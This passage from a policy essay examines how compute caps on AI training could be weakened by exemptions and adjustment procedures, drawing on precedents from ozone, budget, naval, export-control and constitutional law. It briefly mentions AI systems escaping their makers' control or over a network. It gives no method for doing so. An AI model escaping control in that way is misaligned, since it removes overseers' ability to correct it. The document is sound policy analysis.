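| 2008 | 5,356 | 21% |
| 2009 | 4,262 | 17% |
| 2010 | 3,233 | 13% |
| 2011 | 2,055 | 8% |
| 2012 | 1,023 | 4% |
| 2013 | 562 | 2% |
| 2014 | 442 | 2% |
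| 2015 | 377 | 1% |
| 2016 | 235 | 1% |
| 2017 | 0 | 0% |

In 2004, the treaty still allowed the United States to produce or import 7,658 tons. The exemption for 2005 was larger than that, although some of it had to come from stockpiles. Over 12 years, the exemptions totaled about 41,900 tons. Staying at the 1991 level would have allowed about 306,000 tons over the same period, so the exemptions undid roughly 14 percent of the reduction from that level. Keeping the 2004 limit would have allowed about 91,900 tons, so the exemptions undid almost half of the final cut to zero.

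Damage to the ozone layer depends on total emissions, so a large exemption for methyl bromide did limited harm because it shrank every year. The concentration of methyl bromide in the air fell from about 9 parts per trillion in the late 1990s to below 7 by the late 2010s.

The treaty never capped methyl bromide for quarantine, which means fumigating traded goods and wooden pallets to keep pests from spreading abroad. The world uses around 10,000 tons a year for this, and no committee has to approve the amount. It has stayed fairly steady for two decades, while the critical uses almost disappeared. The European Union banned quarantine use as well in 2010, which suggests that many other countries could have used much less.

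### The pause on gain-of-function research

In 2014, workers at American government laboratories mishandled live anthrax and found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room. That October, the government paused new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or easier for them to catch through the air. Scientists call these experiments gain-of-function research.

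The pause stopped 21 projects, but the head of the funding agency could exempt research that was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security". Over the next three years, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) exempted ten of the 21, five on influenza and five on MERS.

Some of these decisions had good reasons. MERS was killing people in the Middle East, and researchers wanted to adapt the virus to mice so they could test drugs and vaccines. But the government had paused the work partly because a single accident might start a pandemic. If all 21 projects were equally risky, exempting ten left about 48 percent of the danger in place. If most of the danger came from one or two influenza experiments, the share left in place depended almost entirely on whether those were exempt, and the count of ten out of 21 is a poor measure of it.

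Some work escaped the pause without an exemption because officials decided that it fell outside the definition. In 2016, the NIH let the nonprofit EcoHealth Alliance go on funding experiments in Wuhan that combined parts of different bat coronaviruses, on the condition that the researchers stop and tell the agency if a new virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. The NIH told Congress in 2021 that EcoHealth had failed to report such a result promptly, which EcoHealth disputed. (The NIH also said that these viruses were too distantly related to the one that causes COVID-19 to have become it.) The limit was sensible, but the agency relied on the people doing the experiments to report when they had exceeded it.

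A developer with permission to train above a compute cap could be in the same position. Its license might require it to stop if the model showed signs of dangerous hacking ability, and the developer itself would run the tests.

### War spending outside the budget caps

The 2011 law that ended that year's fight over the debt ceiling also set caps through 2021 on discretionary spending, the part of the federal budget that Congress decides each year. Because the United States was still fighting in Afghanistan, the law raised the cap by any amount that Congress and the president both labeled as funding for overseas wars. It did not define what counted as a war cost.

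The Pentagon's war account was about $115 billion in 2012 and between about $59 billion and $85 billion in most later years. The number of troops in Afghanistan and Iraq fell much more steeply. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2018 that, since 2006, an average of more than $50 billion a year in war funding had paid for lasting activities that belonged in the ordinary budget.

Both parties used the account to get around the caps. In 2015, Republicans in Congress moved $38 billion of ordinary military spending into it to increase the defense budget without raising the cap. President Obama vetoed the defense bill, and the two sides agreed to higher caps, but some ordinary spending stayed in the war account. In 2019, the Trump administration openly asked for about $98 billion in war funding for the military's regular needs. Congress refused and raised the caps again.

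The exception began with a real war. The people who wanted to spend the money also decided how to label it, so they could abuse the exception without inventing an emergency. A compute cap with an exception for "national security" would invite the same abuse, because a developer could describe almost any powerful model as useful against China.

### Germany's debt brake

Germany added a "debt brake" to its constitution in 2009. It limits the federal government's structural deficit, the part not caused by a weak economy, to 0.35 percent of GDP. Parliament can suspend the limit for a natural disaster or an unusual emergency beyond the state's control, but a majority of all members must vote to do so and adopt a plan to repay the extra debt.

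Parliament suspended the brake in 2020 because of the pandemic, and again in 2021 and 2022. The government did not need all the borrowing parliament had approved for 2021. In early 2022 its coalition moved the unused €60 billion into a climate fund for later years, and opposition lawmakers sued over the transfer.

The Federal Constitutional Court struck down the transfer in November 2023, and the climate fund lost all €60 billion. The court held that the government had not adequately explained how climate spending would help overcome the pandemic emergency, and that it could not declare an emergency in one year and save the borrowing for later years. The court also objected that Parliament had changed the 2021 budget after 2021 was over.

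The ruling enforced the limit more firmly than anything in the American budget law, and it made the limit harder for the government to stay within. Late in 2023, parliament declared another emergency for that year. The governing coalition broke up a year later in a quarrel over the budget. In March 2025, Germany amended its constitution so that defense spending above 1 percent of GDP no longer counts toward the brake. The outgoing parliament passed the amendment after an election because supporters would have struggled to find a two-thirds majority in the new one.

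The defense exemption has no upper limit. If Germany spends 3.5 percent of GDP on defense, it can borrow up to 2.5 percent of GDP outside the brake, about seven times the 0.35 percent that the brake still allows for everything else. Germany had a serious reason for the exemption, since Russia was at war in Ukraine and Germans doubted that the United States would defend them. The reason for a military exemption from an AI cap would also be serious, and probably similar.

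### Battleships and a rival's secret

Britain, France and the United States agreed in the London Naval Treaty of 1936 to build no battleship larger than 35,000 tons. Because Japan had walked out of the talks, they added a provision known as an escalator clause, which let a member exceed the limits if a country outside the treaty built a ship that broke them. The member could exceed them only as far as its own security required, and had to notify and consult the others first.

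Early in 1938, the three governments asked Japan whether it was building larger ships. Japan refused to say. The governments took the refusal as a sign that it was, and in June they raised the limit to 45,000 tons. Britain said it would stop at 40,000 for the time being. The United States used the new limit for its Iowa-class battleships. The outbreak of war in 1939 ended any real prospect of limiting battleships by treaty.

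The members had guessed correctly but too low. Japan had begun building the *Yamato* in November 1937, and it displaced more than 60,000 tons.

The clause did some good. Without it, each member would have had to either leave the treaty or accept weaker ships than Japan's. Instead, the members raised the limit together, to a stated number, and kept telling each other what they were building. But the clause also meant that the treaty limited its members only as long as Japan chose to stay within the treaty's terms.

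An escalator clause would be easier to trigger by mistake in an AI treaty than in a naval one. Spies can watch a battleship being built over several years, but a government might suspect a secret training run because of a rumor or an unexplained purchase of chips. American analysts once accused the Soviet Union of breaking the nuclear test limit because they had misjudged the rock at the Soviet test site. If a similar error raised an AI cap, developers could train a dangerous model before anyone corrected the error.

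### What the EU law and the Sanders-Casar bill leave out

The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", or to systems and models developed solely for scientific research. Developers of general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Free, open models are exempt from some documentation requirements unless they pose a systemic risk.

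These gaps do relatively little harm in the Act, because it imposes duties above 10^25 operations and does not ban training, but they could seriously weaken a cap. For example, the Act generally excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market. All training happens before that point, so a cap with the same exclusion would ban almost nothing.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is much stricter. The summary by Sanders and Casar says that "no person or entity" may develop or deploy superintelligence, and it lists no exception for the armed forces, intelligence agencies or universities. The sponsors' release on the introduced bill, as reprinted in the Orlando Advocate, lists none either.

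According to *La carrera de la IA podría tener un nuevo freno*, a report from the Spanish technology site Teknófilo, the bill has narrow exceptions. During the pause, a developer could modify a covered model to remove a forbidden precursor trait or to disable the model. Developers would therefore not be barred from both keeping a model and changing it. Whistleblowers might also be exempt from the ten-year ban from the industry.

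The armed forces may be exempt even without a written exemption. American courts presume that the word "person" in a statute does not include the federal government. The Supreme Court relied on that presumption in *Return Mail v. United States Postal Service* (2019), when it held that a federal agency could not use a procedure for challenging patents that was open to any "person". "Entity" is a broader word, and a definition in the bill could settle whether it includes federal agencies. But Congress would be wise to name those agencies expressly if it wanted the ban to cover the Pentagon.

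### Soldiers and spies

A military exemption would be the hardest for a government to refuse, and it could undo most of a cap. Armed forces can afford very large training runs and can keep them secret. They also have reasons to want the abilities that supporters of a cap fear most, including hacking and deception.

Even a small exemption could leave enough chips for a very large training run. If the world had 10 million advanced AI chips (a round figure) and a treaty exempted 1 percent of them for military use, those 100,000 chips, running at the speed Meta reported for Llama 3, would perform 10^25 operations in about three days and 10^27 in under ten months. Scher and colleagues make a similar point about chips that inspectors fail to find, arguing that the danger depends on the number of chips rather than their share of the world's total.

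The strength of a cap depends heavily on what it lets the military do. The armed forces could run an existing model to sort satellite images, or train a small model to guide a drone, without an exemption from a training cap. They would need one only to train a general-purpose model above the limit, so lawmakers could refuse that exemption and still leave them with most of the AI they use today. Generals would reply that the next model might be the one that matters in a war.

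Private companies would probably train the models that a military exemption allows. A developer with a Pentagon contract could lawfully train a model above the cap and learn which methods work at that size. Its engineers could then use that knowledge in the company's civilian products. The EU's AI Act covers a military system once somebody uses it for civilian purposes. A similar rule under a training cap would come too late, because the model would already exist.

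The exemption would also damage any agreement with China. An inspector barred from a military data center cannot tell whether the chips inside are running logistics software or training a model with 10^27 operations. Each government would have to assume that the other was training such models in its exempt buildings. For a treaty, this is probably a stronger objection than the risk of an accident, because it could lead both sides to keep racing in secret.

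### Universities and laboratories

Academic researchers have little need for an exemption, because so little of their work comes near the limits. AlphaFold 2, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, took roughly 3 × 10^21 operations to train, by Epoch AI's estimate. A cap of 10^25 operations would be about 3,000 times higher.

MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations would affect a few more scientists. ESM3, a 2024 model that designs new proteins, took about 1.07 × 10^24 operations to train, slightly over the limit. The draft treaty would encourage exemptions for safe, specialized AI, and Scher and colleagues give self-driving cars as an example. Such an exemption could be hard to write because a model like ESM3 is specialized and could help develop medicines, but biology is also a field in which a specialized model could do great harm.

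An exemption based on who does the research would be easy to exploit. A company could pay a university to train a model above the cap and then hire the researchers. An exemption for "research" would be even easier to exploit, since every leading AI company describes its work as research.

Safety researchers have a stronger claim to an exemption, because they can't study how a very large model misbehaves without having one. Governments faced a similar problem after smallpox stopped spreading naturally in 1977, because laboratories kept samples of the virus for research. In 1978, Janet Parker, a photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, died of smallpox that almost certainly came from the laboratory on the floor below. Countries later destroyed their samples or sent them to two laboratories, in the United States and Russia, that the World Health Organization inspects. A cap could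 likewise allow large models for safety research at one or two isolated sites, though a model, unlike a virus, can escape over a network connection.

### Models that already exist

A cap on training doesn't affect existing models unless the law also covers them, and under the Sanders-Casar bill people could keep using most of them. But if a model had one of the forbidden precursor traits, its developer would have to disconnect it from the internet. Teknófilo reports that a developer that could not show within 30 days that the trait was gone would have to disable the model.

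Exempting existing models probably adds less risk than any other exemption. People have used these models for months or years, so regulators know more about their dangers than about those of any new system. The risk would rise if developers could make them much more capable without further training. Scher and colleagues warn that once somebody has trained a model capable of causing a catastrophe, limits on training are not enough and governments must also control how people run it.

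American growers also kept stockpiles of methyl bromide from before the ban, but they used them up. Using a model doesn't deplete it, and anyone with a copy can make more, so the exemption for old models would last as long as people found them useful.

### A system to stop a system

An escalator clause lets a country exceed a cap if its rival does so first. The argument for one is strongest when the rival can control what it builds. If China trained a model that was very good at breaking into computers and used it against American power stations, the United States might need a similarly capable model to find and repair weaknesses before China exploited them. An escalator clause would let it train one without leaving the treaty.

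The clause makes much less sense when the danger is an AI system that nobody can control, which is what most worries supporters of a cap. A country can use a new battleship to fight a rival's, but if China had built an uncontrollable system, an American one would add to the danger. Scher and colleagues would instead have the members act against the offender, starting with diplomacy and sanctions and, if necessary, disrupting the project. They admit that leaders might someday have to weigh the risk of a rival's secret project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

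A country would rarely know which of these situations it was in. The same intelligence report might fit either a dangerous weapon or a machine about to escape its makers, and officials who wanted to resume training would favor the first reading. A narrower clause could let a country give more users access to existing defensive tools, but allow new training only after a delay in which other members could inspect the evidence. The delay would be harmful if the threat was real. Scher and colleagues guess that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months, so a delay of even three months would use up half of that lead.

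### Why a cap may need exemptions

A cap without exemptions protects nobody if it never becomes law. Suppose a strict cap has a 20 percent chance of passing, and a version with a military exemption has a 60 percent chance. The weaker version is three times as likely to pass, so it is the better choice if it keeps more than a third of the protection. A pollution cap with an exemption would almost always meet that test. But if the harm depends on the most powerful system, a cap that exempts the leading developer might keep only a tenth of the protection, and the strict cap would be the better choice.

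Exemptions can also help a limit last. American law originally required a phaseout of methyl bromide by 2001, earlier than the treaty did. Farmers objected, and in 1998 Congress moved the date to 2005 and adopted the treaty's exemptions. Those exemptions were generous, but they ended, and so did nearly all American use of the gas outside quarantine. The Delaney Clause, by contrast, had no exception for trivial risks, and Congress responded by removing pesticides from its coverage altogether.

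People who think the danger is extreme can reasonably reply that if a single exempt project could be fatal, a short pause without exemptions is better than a durable cap with one. They might also doubt that an exemption would win much support, since a company that did not receive one would still oppose the cap and would now also call it unfair. The company could cite the exemption in court as evidence against the cap, as the trucking company did in *Kassel*.

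Lawmakers can sometimes avoid exemptions by writing a less restrictive limit that applies to everyone. A cap of 10^26 would spare many more harmless projects than a cap of 10^25 with a list of favored users, and inspectors would not have to check who was using the chips or why. But it would also let the most careless developer train at ten times the scale, while an exemption for a careful developer would not.

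### How to write an exemption that does less damage

Several features kept the methyl bromide exemption from growing. Each authorization covered one year, so growers had to justify their request again every year, and it could be refused if a new fumigant or technique had become available. The treaty's members published the number of tons for every country and crop, and other governments and outside specialists could challenge those amounts before they took effect. The treaty also limited emergency use. A country could use up to 20 tons without waiting for approval, and the other members then examined whether the emergency had justified it.

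The American war account had an annual vote and a published total, but people still abused it for a decade. No one outside Congress and the White House could rule that an expense had nothing to do with a war. Germany's constitutional court provided this kind of outside check. The naval treaty had no court, but when its members raised the limit on size, they set a new number instead of dropping the limit.

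A compute cap could require each exemption to name one training run, state its maximum number of operations and expire within a year if the developer had not started the run. Officials could publish the number of exempt runs and their combined compute without revealing what each was for. The people reviewing exemption requests would need access to classified work and would have to come from outside the agency making the request.

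For AI, the review before training matters far more than the published total, because the harm may come from a single run. Even if exempt runs used only 2 percent of the world's computing, one of them could produce the most powerful model in existence. An expiry date is also weaker than it was for a fumigant. The gas was gone from the field within weeks when a grower's permission ran out, but a developer still has the model when its permission ends. The exemption would therefore have to specify from the beginning who keeps the only copy and when they must delete it.

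## How limits are adjusted, and by whom

Unlike an exemption, which lets one developer exceed a cap, an adjustment changes the cap for everyone. Any compute cap meant to last will need adjusting, because better algorithms let developers train more capable models with the same amount of compute every year. Whoever sets the cap can keep it as strict as the legislature intended, or effectively abolish it by raising it a few times, without repealing the law.

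### The procedures on paper

| Law or proposal | Who can change the number | Direction | Further approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (10^25) | European Commission | Up or down | European Parliament or Council can block it |
| California SB 53 (10^26) | State legislature | Up or down | Governor, as for any law |
| Sanders-Casar bill (10^25) | Secretary of the new department, every year | Apparently up or down | Apparently none |
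| S. 2938 (10^26) | Secretary of Energy proposes | Up or down | Congress must pass a law |
| FRONTIER Act (10^26) | Federal officials | Up only | None from Congress |
| MIRI draft treaty (10^24) | Member governments, led by the United States and China | Up or down | Depends on the council's voting rules |

The Sanders-Casar bill gives the most power to one person, the secretary, who would adjust the threshold annually, according to the Standard. The Standard mentions no restriction on the direction or size of the change. Roll Call reports that a new board would give the department scientific and technical advice, but an advisory role would not let the board veto a change. Raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^27 would free almost every developer from the pause while it was formally still in force.

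Under S. 2938, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition of an advanced AI system, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution before it took effect. The bill's text does not require the new definition to be a number, so the secretary could propose replacing compute with a test of ability. It also has no fast-track procedure for the vote, so a minority of senators could block even a change that experts agreed was urgent. Every year, the secretary would have to send Congress an updated plan for federal oversight, including ways to keep up with algorithmic efficiency.

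California likewise leaves the decision to its legislature. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions, but legislators may ignore the advice. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have let a new state office update the definition of a covered model from 2027, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis of the bill's amendments. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. A proposed ballot initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, would let a commission adjust its threshold of 10^26 by regulation. Such a clause matters more in an initiative because California's legislature generally can't amend a law that voters passed unless the law allows it.

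The European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold by itself, but it must first consult experts from the member states and then notify the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments. The change takes effect only if neither of them blocks it within three months, a period that either can extend by another three. Under the Act, the Commission must amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, including better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The threshold was still 10^25 in late 2026.

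In the MIRI draft, a technical body would coordinate the restrictions, and an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement. Scher and colleagues want few parties involved in changing the agreement so that those parties can respond quickly. But if both members had to agree to each change, either could block a reduction, and the cap would weaken as algorithms improved.

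### Export limits on computers, 1995 to 2002

The closest precedent for an adjustable compute limit is an American export rule. In the 1990s the government rated computers in MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) and required a license to export powerful ones. In October 1995, President Clinton divided the world into four groups of countries. Close allies could buy almost anything, while countries such as Iran and North Korea could buy almost nothing. The most disputed limits applied to a group of about 50 countries that included China, Russia, India and Pakistan.

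| Announced | License needed for military buyers above (MTOPS) | License needed for civilian buyers above (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The civilian limit rose 27-fold in a little over six years, while a computer that doubled in power every 18 months would have become about 18 times as powerful. The military limit rose 95-fold.

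Congress tried to slow this down. In 1996 the computer maker Silicon Graphics sold four machines to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory without a license. Under a law that took effect in February 1998, exporters had to notify the Commerce Department ten days before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to the 50 countries, and officials could then demand a license. The president could raise that level, but only 180 days after sending Congress a report justifying the change. The report had to cover whether buyers could get such computers elsewhere, what military uses the computers might have, and how those uses would affect national security.

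Because of the delay, the export rules soon applied to ordinary products. Apple launched the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer, in August 1999, while the level of 2,000 was still in force, and advertised it with footage of tanks because the rules covered it. American computer makers lobbied for higher limits. Congress never stopped an increase, and in October 2000 it cut the waiting period to 60 days.

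The official reason for raising the limits was nearly always that powerful computers were becoming widely available. The 1995 decision relied on a Stanford study, which forecast that machines near the new limit would soon be too common to control. In 1999 and 2000, the Clinton administration pointed to business computers built from several ordinary processors. In January 2001, it added that buyers could link weaker machines together, which made limits on single machines less and less useful. The Bush administration justified the 2002 increase by the expected spread of servers with 32 processors.

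In 1998 Congress's audit office, then called the General Accounting Office, found that the Stanford study had no empirical evidence for its claim that the computers were uncontrollable, and had not analyzed what countries of concern could do with them. In 2000 the office agreed that linked machines had made the system ineffective, and called MTOPS an outdated measure. But in 2002 it complained that the latest report to Congress still didn't properly address the security questions. Computers between the old limit and the new one would help some countries that had struggled to build such machines themselves.

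The law required reasons for an increase but provided no way to reject bad ones. An increase took effect unless Congress passed another law to stop it, and the companies that wanted the increase were much better organized than anyone who opposed it. A compute cap with a similar procedure would probably rise too. If the cap tracked the size of the largest training runs, and these grew fourfold each year, it would rise about 4,100-fold in six years.

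Foreign availability was a better reason for raising the export limits than it would be for raising an AI cap. The export rules were meant to stop other countries from getting the computers, so requiring a license did little good if the buyer could get the same machine elsewhere. If a foreign company trained a model above an American cap, the cap would protect Americans less, but an American model of the same size would be no safer than before.

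### Changing the unit instead of the number

In 2006 the Commerce Department replaced MTOPS with a measure called adjusted peak performance. It is calculated from the speed of each processor:

adjusted peak performance = sum of (weight × operations per second)

The new measure counts only arithmetic on long, precise numbers. It multiplies each processor's speed by 0.9 for vector processors, which specialize in operating on many numbers at once, and by 0.3 for the rest. A machine with 1,000 ordinary processors, each performing 10^10 operations per second, would have a raw speed of 10^13 but an adjusted speed of 3 × 10^12. The change concentrated the controls on specialized supercomputers and relaxed them for machines built from common parts. The limit on adjusted speed began at 0.75 × 10^12 operations per second and had reached 29 × 10^12 by 2018.

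The same thing could happen to a compute cap without anyone changing the figure in the law. Developers increasingly train with shorter, less precise numbers, which chips can process faster. If an official decided that an 8-bit operation counted as half a 16-bit one, a developer using 8-bit arithmetic could perform 2 × 10^25 operations under a cap of 10^25. The rule might be sensible, but it would double the limit for that developer. A statute that protects the figure from change should also specify who may change how operations are counted.

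Officials with power over chip exports have sometimes tightened the rules quickly. In October 2022, the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of chips that combined high processing power with fast links to other chips. Nvidia then designed a version with slower links for Chinese buyers. A year later the department dropped the test of link speed, which brought that version under the restrictions too. Congress could not easily have done this by passing a law within a year. The government has since used the same discretion to loosen the limits, by licensing sales of more powerful chips to China.

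### The ozone treaty's adjustments

The members of the Montreal Protocol created a procedure for adjusting its limits that has nearly always made them stricter. In 1987 they agreed that developed countries would halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damage the ozone layer, by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 they agreed to end that use completely by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline forward to 1996.

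National parliaments did not have to ratify these changes. A member proposes an adjustment at least six months before a meeting, and the members try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes most of the developing countries that vote and most of the developed countries that vote. The new schedule binds every member six months after the treaty's depositary notifies them. A country that voted against it must comply or leave the treaty.

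This procedure covers only chemicals already in the treaty. To add a new one, the members need an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. An AI treaty could make the same division. A compute cap is certain to need lowering, and members could do that by vote, which is faster. A new restriction on research into algorithms or training data would need fresh consent from each country.

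The United States wrote this one-way design into its own law. A section of the Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to speed up the phaseout of a substance if the treaty's members do so, if scientific evidence shows that a faster schedule may be necessary, or if substitutes make one feasible. The section gives the EPA no power to slow the schedule down. Anyone may petition the agency for a faster phaseout, and it must answer within 180 days.

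The Montreal Protocol succeeded in large part because substitutes for CFCs were available. Chemical companies could sell other coolants and propellants, and some stood to gain from an early ban. A company that gave up training above 10^25 operations would have no equivalent product to sell. The treaty shows that governments can bind themselves to a procedure that tightens a limit, but they might not have accepted it if each reduction had threatened an entire industry.

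American courts may not enforce a limit that a treaty body has changed. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (2006), environmentalists argued that the EPA had allowed more methyl bromide than the treaty members' decisions on exemptions permitted. A federal appeals court held that those decisions were not law that American judges could enforce. Treating them as law, it said, would raise serious constitutional questions, because Congress might then have handed lawmaking to an international body. If the MIRI council lowered its threshold, a statute requiring an American agency to adopt the new number would therefore be legally safer than relying on the council's decision alone.

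### What Congress can hand over

The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, and the Supreme Court has long held that Congress may not give that power away. But Congress may let an agency fill in details if the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide it. The Court has struck down federal laws for lacking such a principle in only two cases, both in 1935.

The latest major test was *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The Federal Communications Commission charges phone companies a fee to subsidize service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries, and it resets the rate every quarter. An advocacy group argued that Congress had to set a numerical ceiling on how much the commission could collect. The Supreme Court upheld the program six to three. Justice Elena Kagan pointed out that an enormous ceiling would satisfy the group's rule without restraining anyone,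 while a description of what the money is for can restrain an agency a good deal.

Congress might use a similar description to guide a secretary who adjusts a compute cap, such as an instruction to set the cap at the highest level that still leaves a wide margin below any system likely to escape human control. Telling the secretary only to adjust the cap every year would be riskier, although a court could look for guidance in the rest of the statute. In *Whitman v. American Trucking* (2001), the Court said that Congress doesn't have to specify how much of a harm is too much, but must give more guidance when it hands over more power. A secretary who could stop most of an industry's research would have a lot of power.

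Lowering the cap would make some previously lawful training a crime, but Congress can delegate that power too. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Court upheld a law that let the attorney general temporarily ban a new drug to avoid "an imminent hazard to the public safety". The law listed what the attorney general had to consider, and defendants could still challenge the ban at trial.

Congress has more trouble than the European Parliament keeping control of powers it delegates. An immigration judge allowed Jagdish Rai Chadha, who had overstayed a student visa, to remain in the United States. The House of Representatives overruled the judge under a statute that let either chamber of Congress do so. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down this one-house veto because Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a bill through both chambers and presenting it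 to the president. Congress therefore could not give the House or Senate a power like the European Parliament's to block a change to the AI Act's threshold.

*Chadha* leaves Congress with two main ways to control a secretary who wants to raise a cap. If increases take effect after a notice period, as they did under the computer limits, opponents have to pass a law to stop one. The president, whose own secretary proposed the increase, would probably veto the bill, and opponents would need 290 representatives and 67 senators to override the veto if everyone voted. If increases need approval by statute, as in S. 2938, 218 representatives can stop one, and so can 41 senators who are willing to filibuster. The second design protects a cap much better against increases, but in S. 2938 it also blocks reductions.

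Courts would also examine whether a change stayed within the statute. Since *Loper Bright*, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law, though they must still respect discretion that Congress has clearly granted.

Courts might read a power to "adjust" the cap narrowly. In *MCI v. AT&T* (1994), the Supreme Court held that the power to "modify" a requirement allowed only moderate changes. If efficiency triples each year, the secretary would have to cut the cap by two-thirds annually to hold ability constant. A developer could argue that cuts this large exceed the power to adjust, and supporters of the cap could say the same of a hundredfold increase. Congress could prevent both disputes by writing the permitted range into the law, for instance any number between 10^23 and 10^25.

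### A pledge that its author could change

A limit is easiest to loosen when the party it binds also controls the procedure for changing it. In a 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause scaling its models if its safety measures could not keep up. The company's board could revise the policy, and a new version took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published safety plans and risk reports.

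The serious argument for the revision is that if one careful company stops and the others continue, the most advanced models will come from less careful companies. But competition is also why pausing puts a company at a disadvantage, so the new condition removes the promise to pause where it would have mattered most. OpenAI's 2025 framework similarly lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

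A statute would stop Anthropic from rewriting its own limit, but a secretary with the power to raise a national cap could face the same argument about China. Restricting the secretary's power would help only if Congress were harder to persuade than the secretary.

### Rules that only tighten

The Clean Air Act suggests one way to restrict that power, which is to let officials lower the cap but allow only Congress to raise it. A company that wanted a higher limit would have to win a public vote in both chambers. Officials could still lower the cap within months if developers found a much more efficient way to train models.

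A tighten-only rule stops the secretary from raising a cap, but the cap still weakens every year it is left unchanged, because training becomes more efficient. A captured agency could therefore weaken the cap by doing nothing. The rule also needs a duty to review the cap, a deadline, and a right for outsiders to sue if the agency misses it. Even then, a court can usually order an agency to decide but cannot choose the number for it.

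The rule also makes it hard to undo a mistaken reduction. Suppose the secretary cuts the cap to 10^23 because of a test that later proves faulty. The secretary could not restore the old cap, so useful projects would have to wait for Congress to raise it. A sensible compromise would let each emergency reduction expire after a year unless the secretary confirmed it with new evidence. Someone who thinks a single mistake could be fatal would accept the drawbacks of a low cap, while someone who expects most models to be harmless would want a way to reverse it.

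### Formulas that need no decision

Congress could avoid relying on officials by writing the adjustment into the law, for example by dividing the cap each year by the expected gain in efficiency. AI companies would then have to persuade Congress to stop a reduction, whereas under a fixed cap they benefit if Congress does nothing.

But estimates of that gain differ so widely that the formula could soon make the cap far too strict or far too loose. The formula would also need a stopping point. If the law assumed a threefold yearly gain, a cap that started at 10^25 operations would fall to about 1.4 × 10^22 after six years. A thousand chips running at the speed Meta reported for Llama 3 could reach that in under ten hours, and inspectors could not watch every group of machines that size.

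The law could tie the cap to measured gains in training efficiency rather than predicted ones. If developers needed 10^25 operations to match a chosen reference model last year and 4 × 10^24 this year, the cap would fall by 60 percent. But developers would supply the evidence, and a company that found a more efficient method would have a good reason to keep quiet about it until after the annual calculation.

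A formula can also track the wrong price. A bill in the Massachusetts Legislature covers models fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million, and it raises the dollar amount each year with consumer prices in the Boston area. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, that many operations cost about $21 million. If the price of computing keeps halving every two years, they will cost about $5 million by 2028. A model fine-tuned with the same number of operations would then fall outside the law, because the dollar threshold rises with consumer prices while computing gets cheaper.

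### Limits that expire

An expiry date forces a legislature to reconsider a limit, but it also lets opponents win by doing nothing. In 1994, Congress banned the sale of many semiautomatic weapons for ten years. The ban lapsed in 2004 because Congress did not renew it, so opponents did not need a majority to repeal it. The testing program in S. 2938 would also end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

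An expiry date in a treaty is easy to verify and has plenty of precedent. But Lennart Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, warns in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) that developers who expected a limit to end could use the last years to prepare for a rapid expansion. They could buy chips, collect data and design models before the deadline, and the treaty might need extra restrictions to stop them. Lobbyists would also know when to concentrate their efforts.

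### Conditions for ending the limit

A law or treaty can specify an event, rather than a date, that shows the limit is no longer needed. Finke calls the event a relaxation condition if it raises the cap and a termination condition if it ends the agreement. He reviewed treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole agreement. They mostly set out how one country may leave.

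He judges a condition mainly by whether it tracks the real danger, but also by whether it leaves countries enough control over their own affairs that they will join, whether everyone can easily verify it, and whether it has worked in earlier treaties. These aims conflict. Anyone can check whether five years have passed, but five years may pass without any progress on safety. A finding that AI has become safe would be far more useful but much harder to agree on.

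The pause proposed by Sanders and Casar would last until a new department was running and had made its rules. Congress could check whether that had happened, but the department could do both while the danger stayed the same. After that, protection would depend on the rules. Sanders's bill in the U.S. Senate would halt data-center construction until legislation "safeguards the public" from AI, which is a looser condition. Congress would presumably judge whether its own law had met it.

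In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely, and strong public support. A vote could settle whether the public agrees, but scientific consensus is harder to establish. Somebody has to decide which scientists count, and many of the people who know the most work for companies that would want the ban lifted.

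Finke considers giving this judgment to a council of experts. The council could estimate the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years with the agreement and without it. But governments might reject its answer because they weighed unemployment differently or accepted more risk. The council could instead decide whether researchers had solved a list of specific problems, such as proving mathematically that a system will obey certain safety rules. That would be easier to verify, but the list might leave out the problem that mattered.

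His recommendation puts off the choice. The limit would last for a fixed period, and a new organization created at the start would set the conditions for safe development afterward. Negotiators could then sign before agreeing on what safety means. They would still need to decide whether the cap continues or lapses if the organization reaches no agreement. A government that wanted to resume training could stall if the cap lapsed automatically, while one that wanted a permanent ban could stall if it continued.

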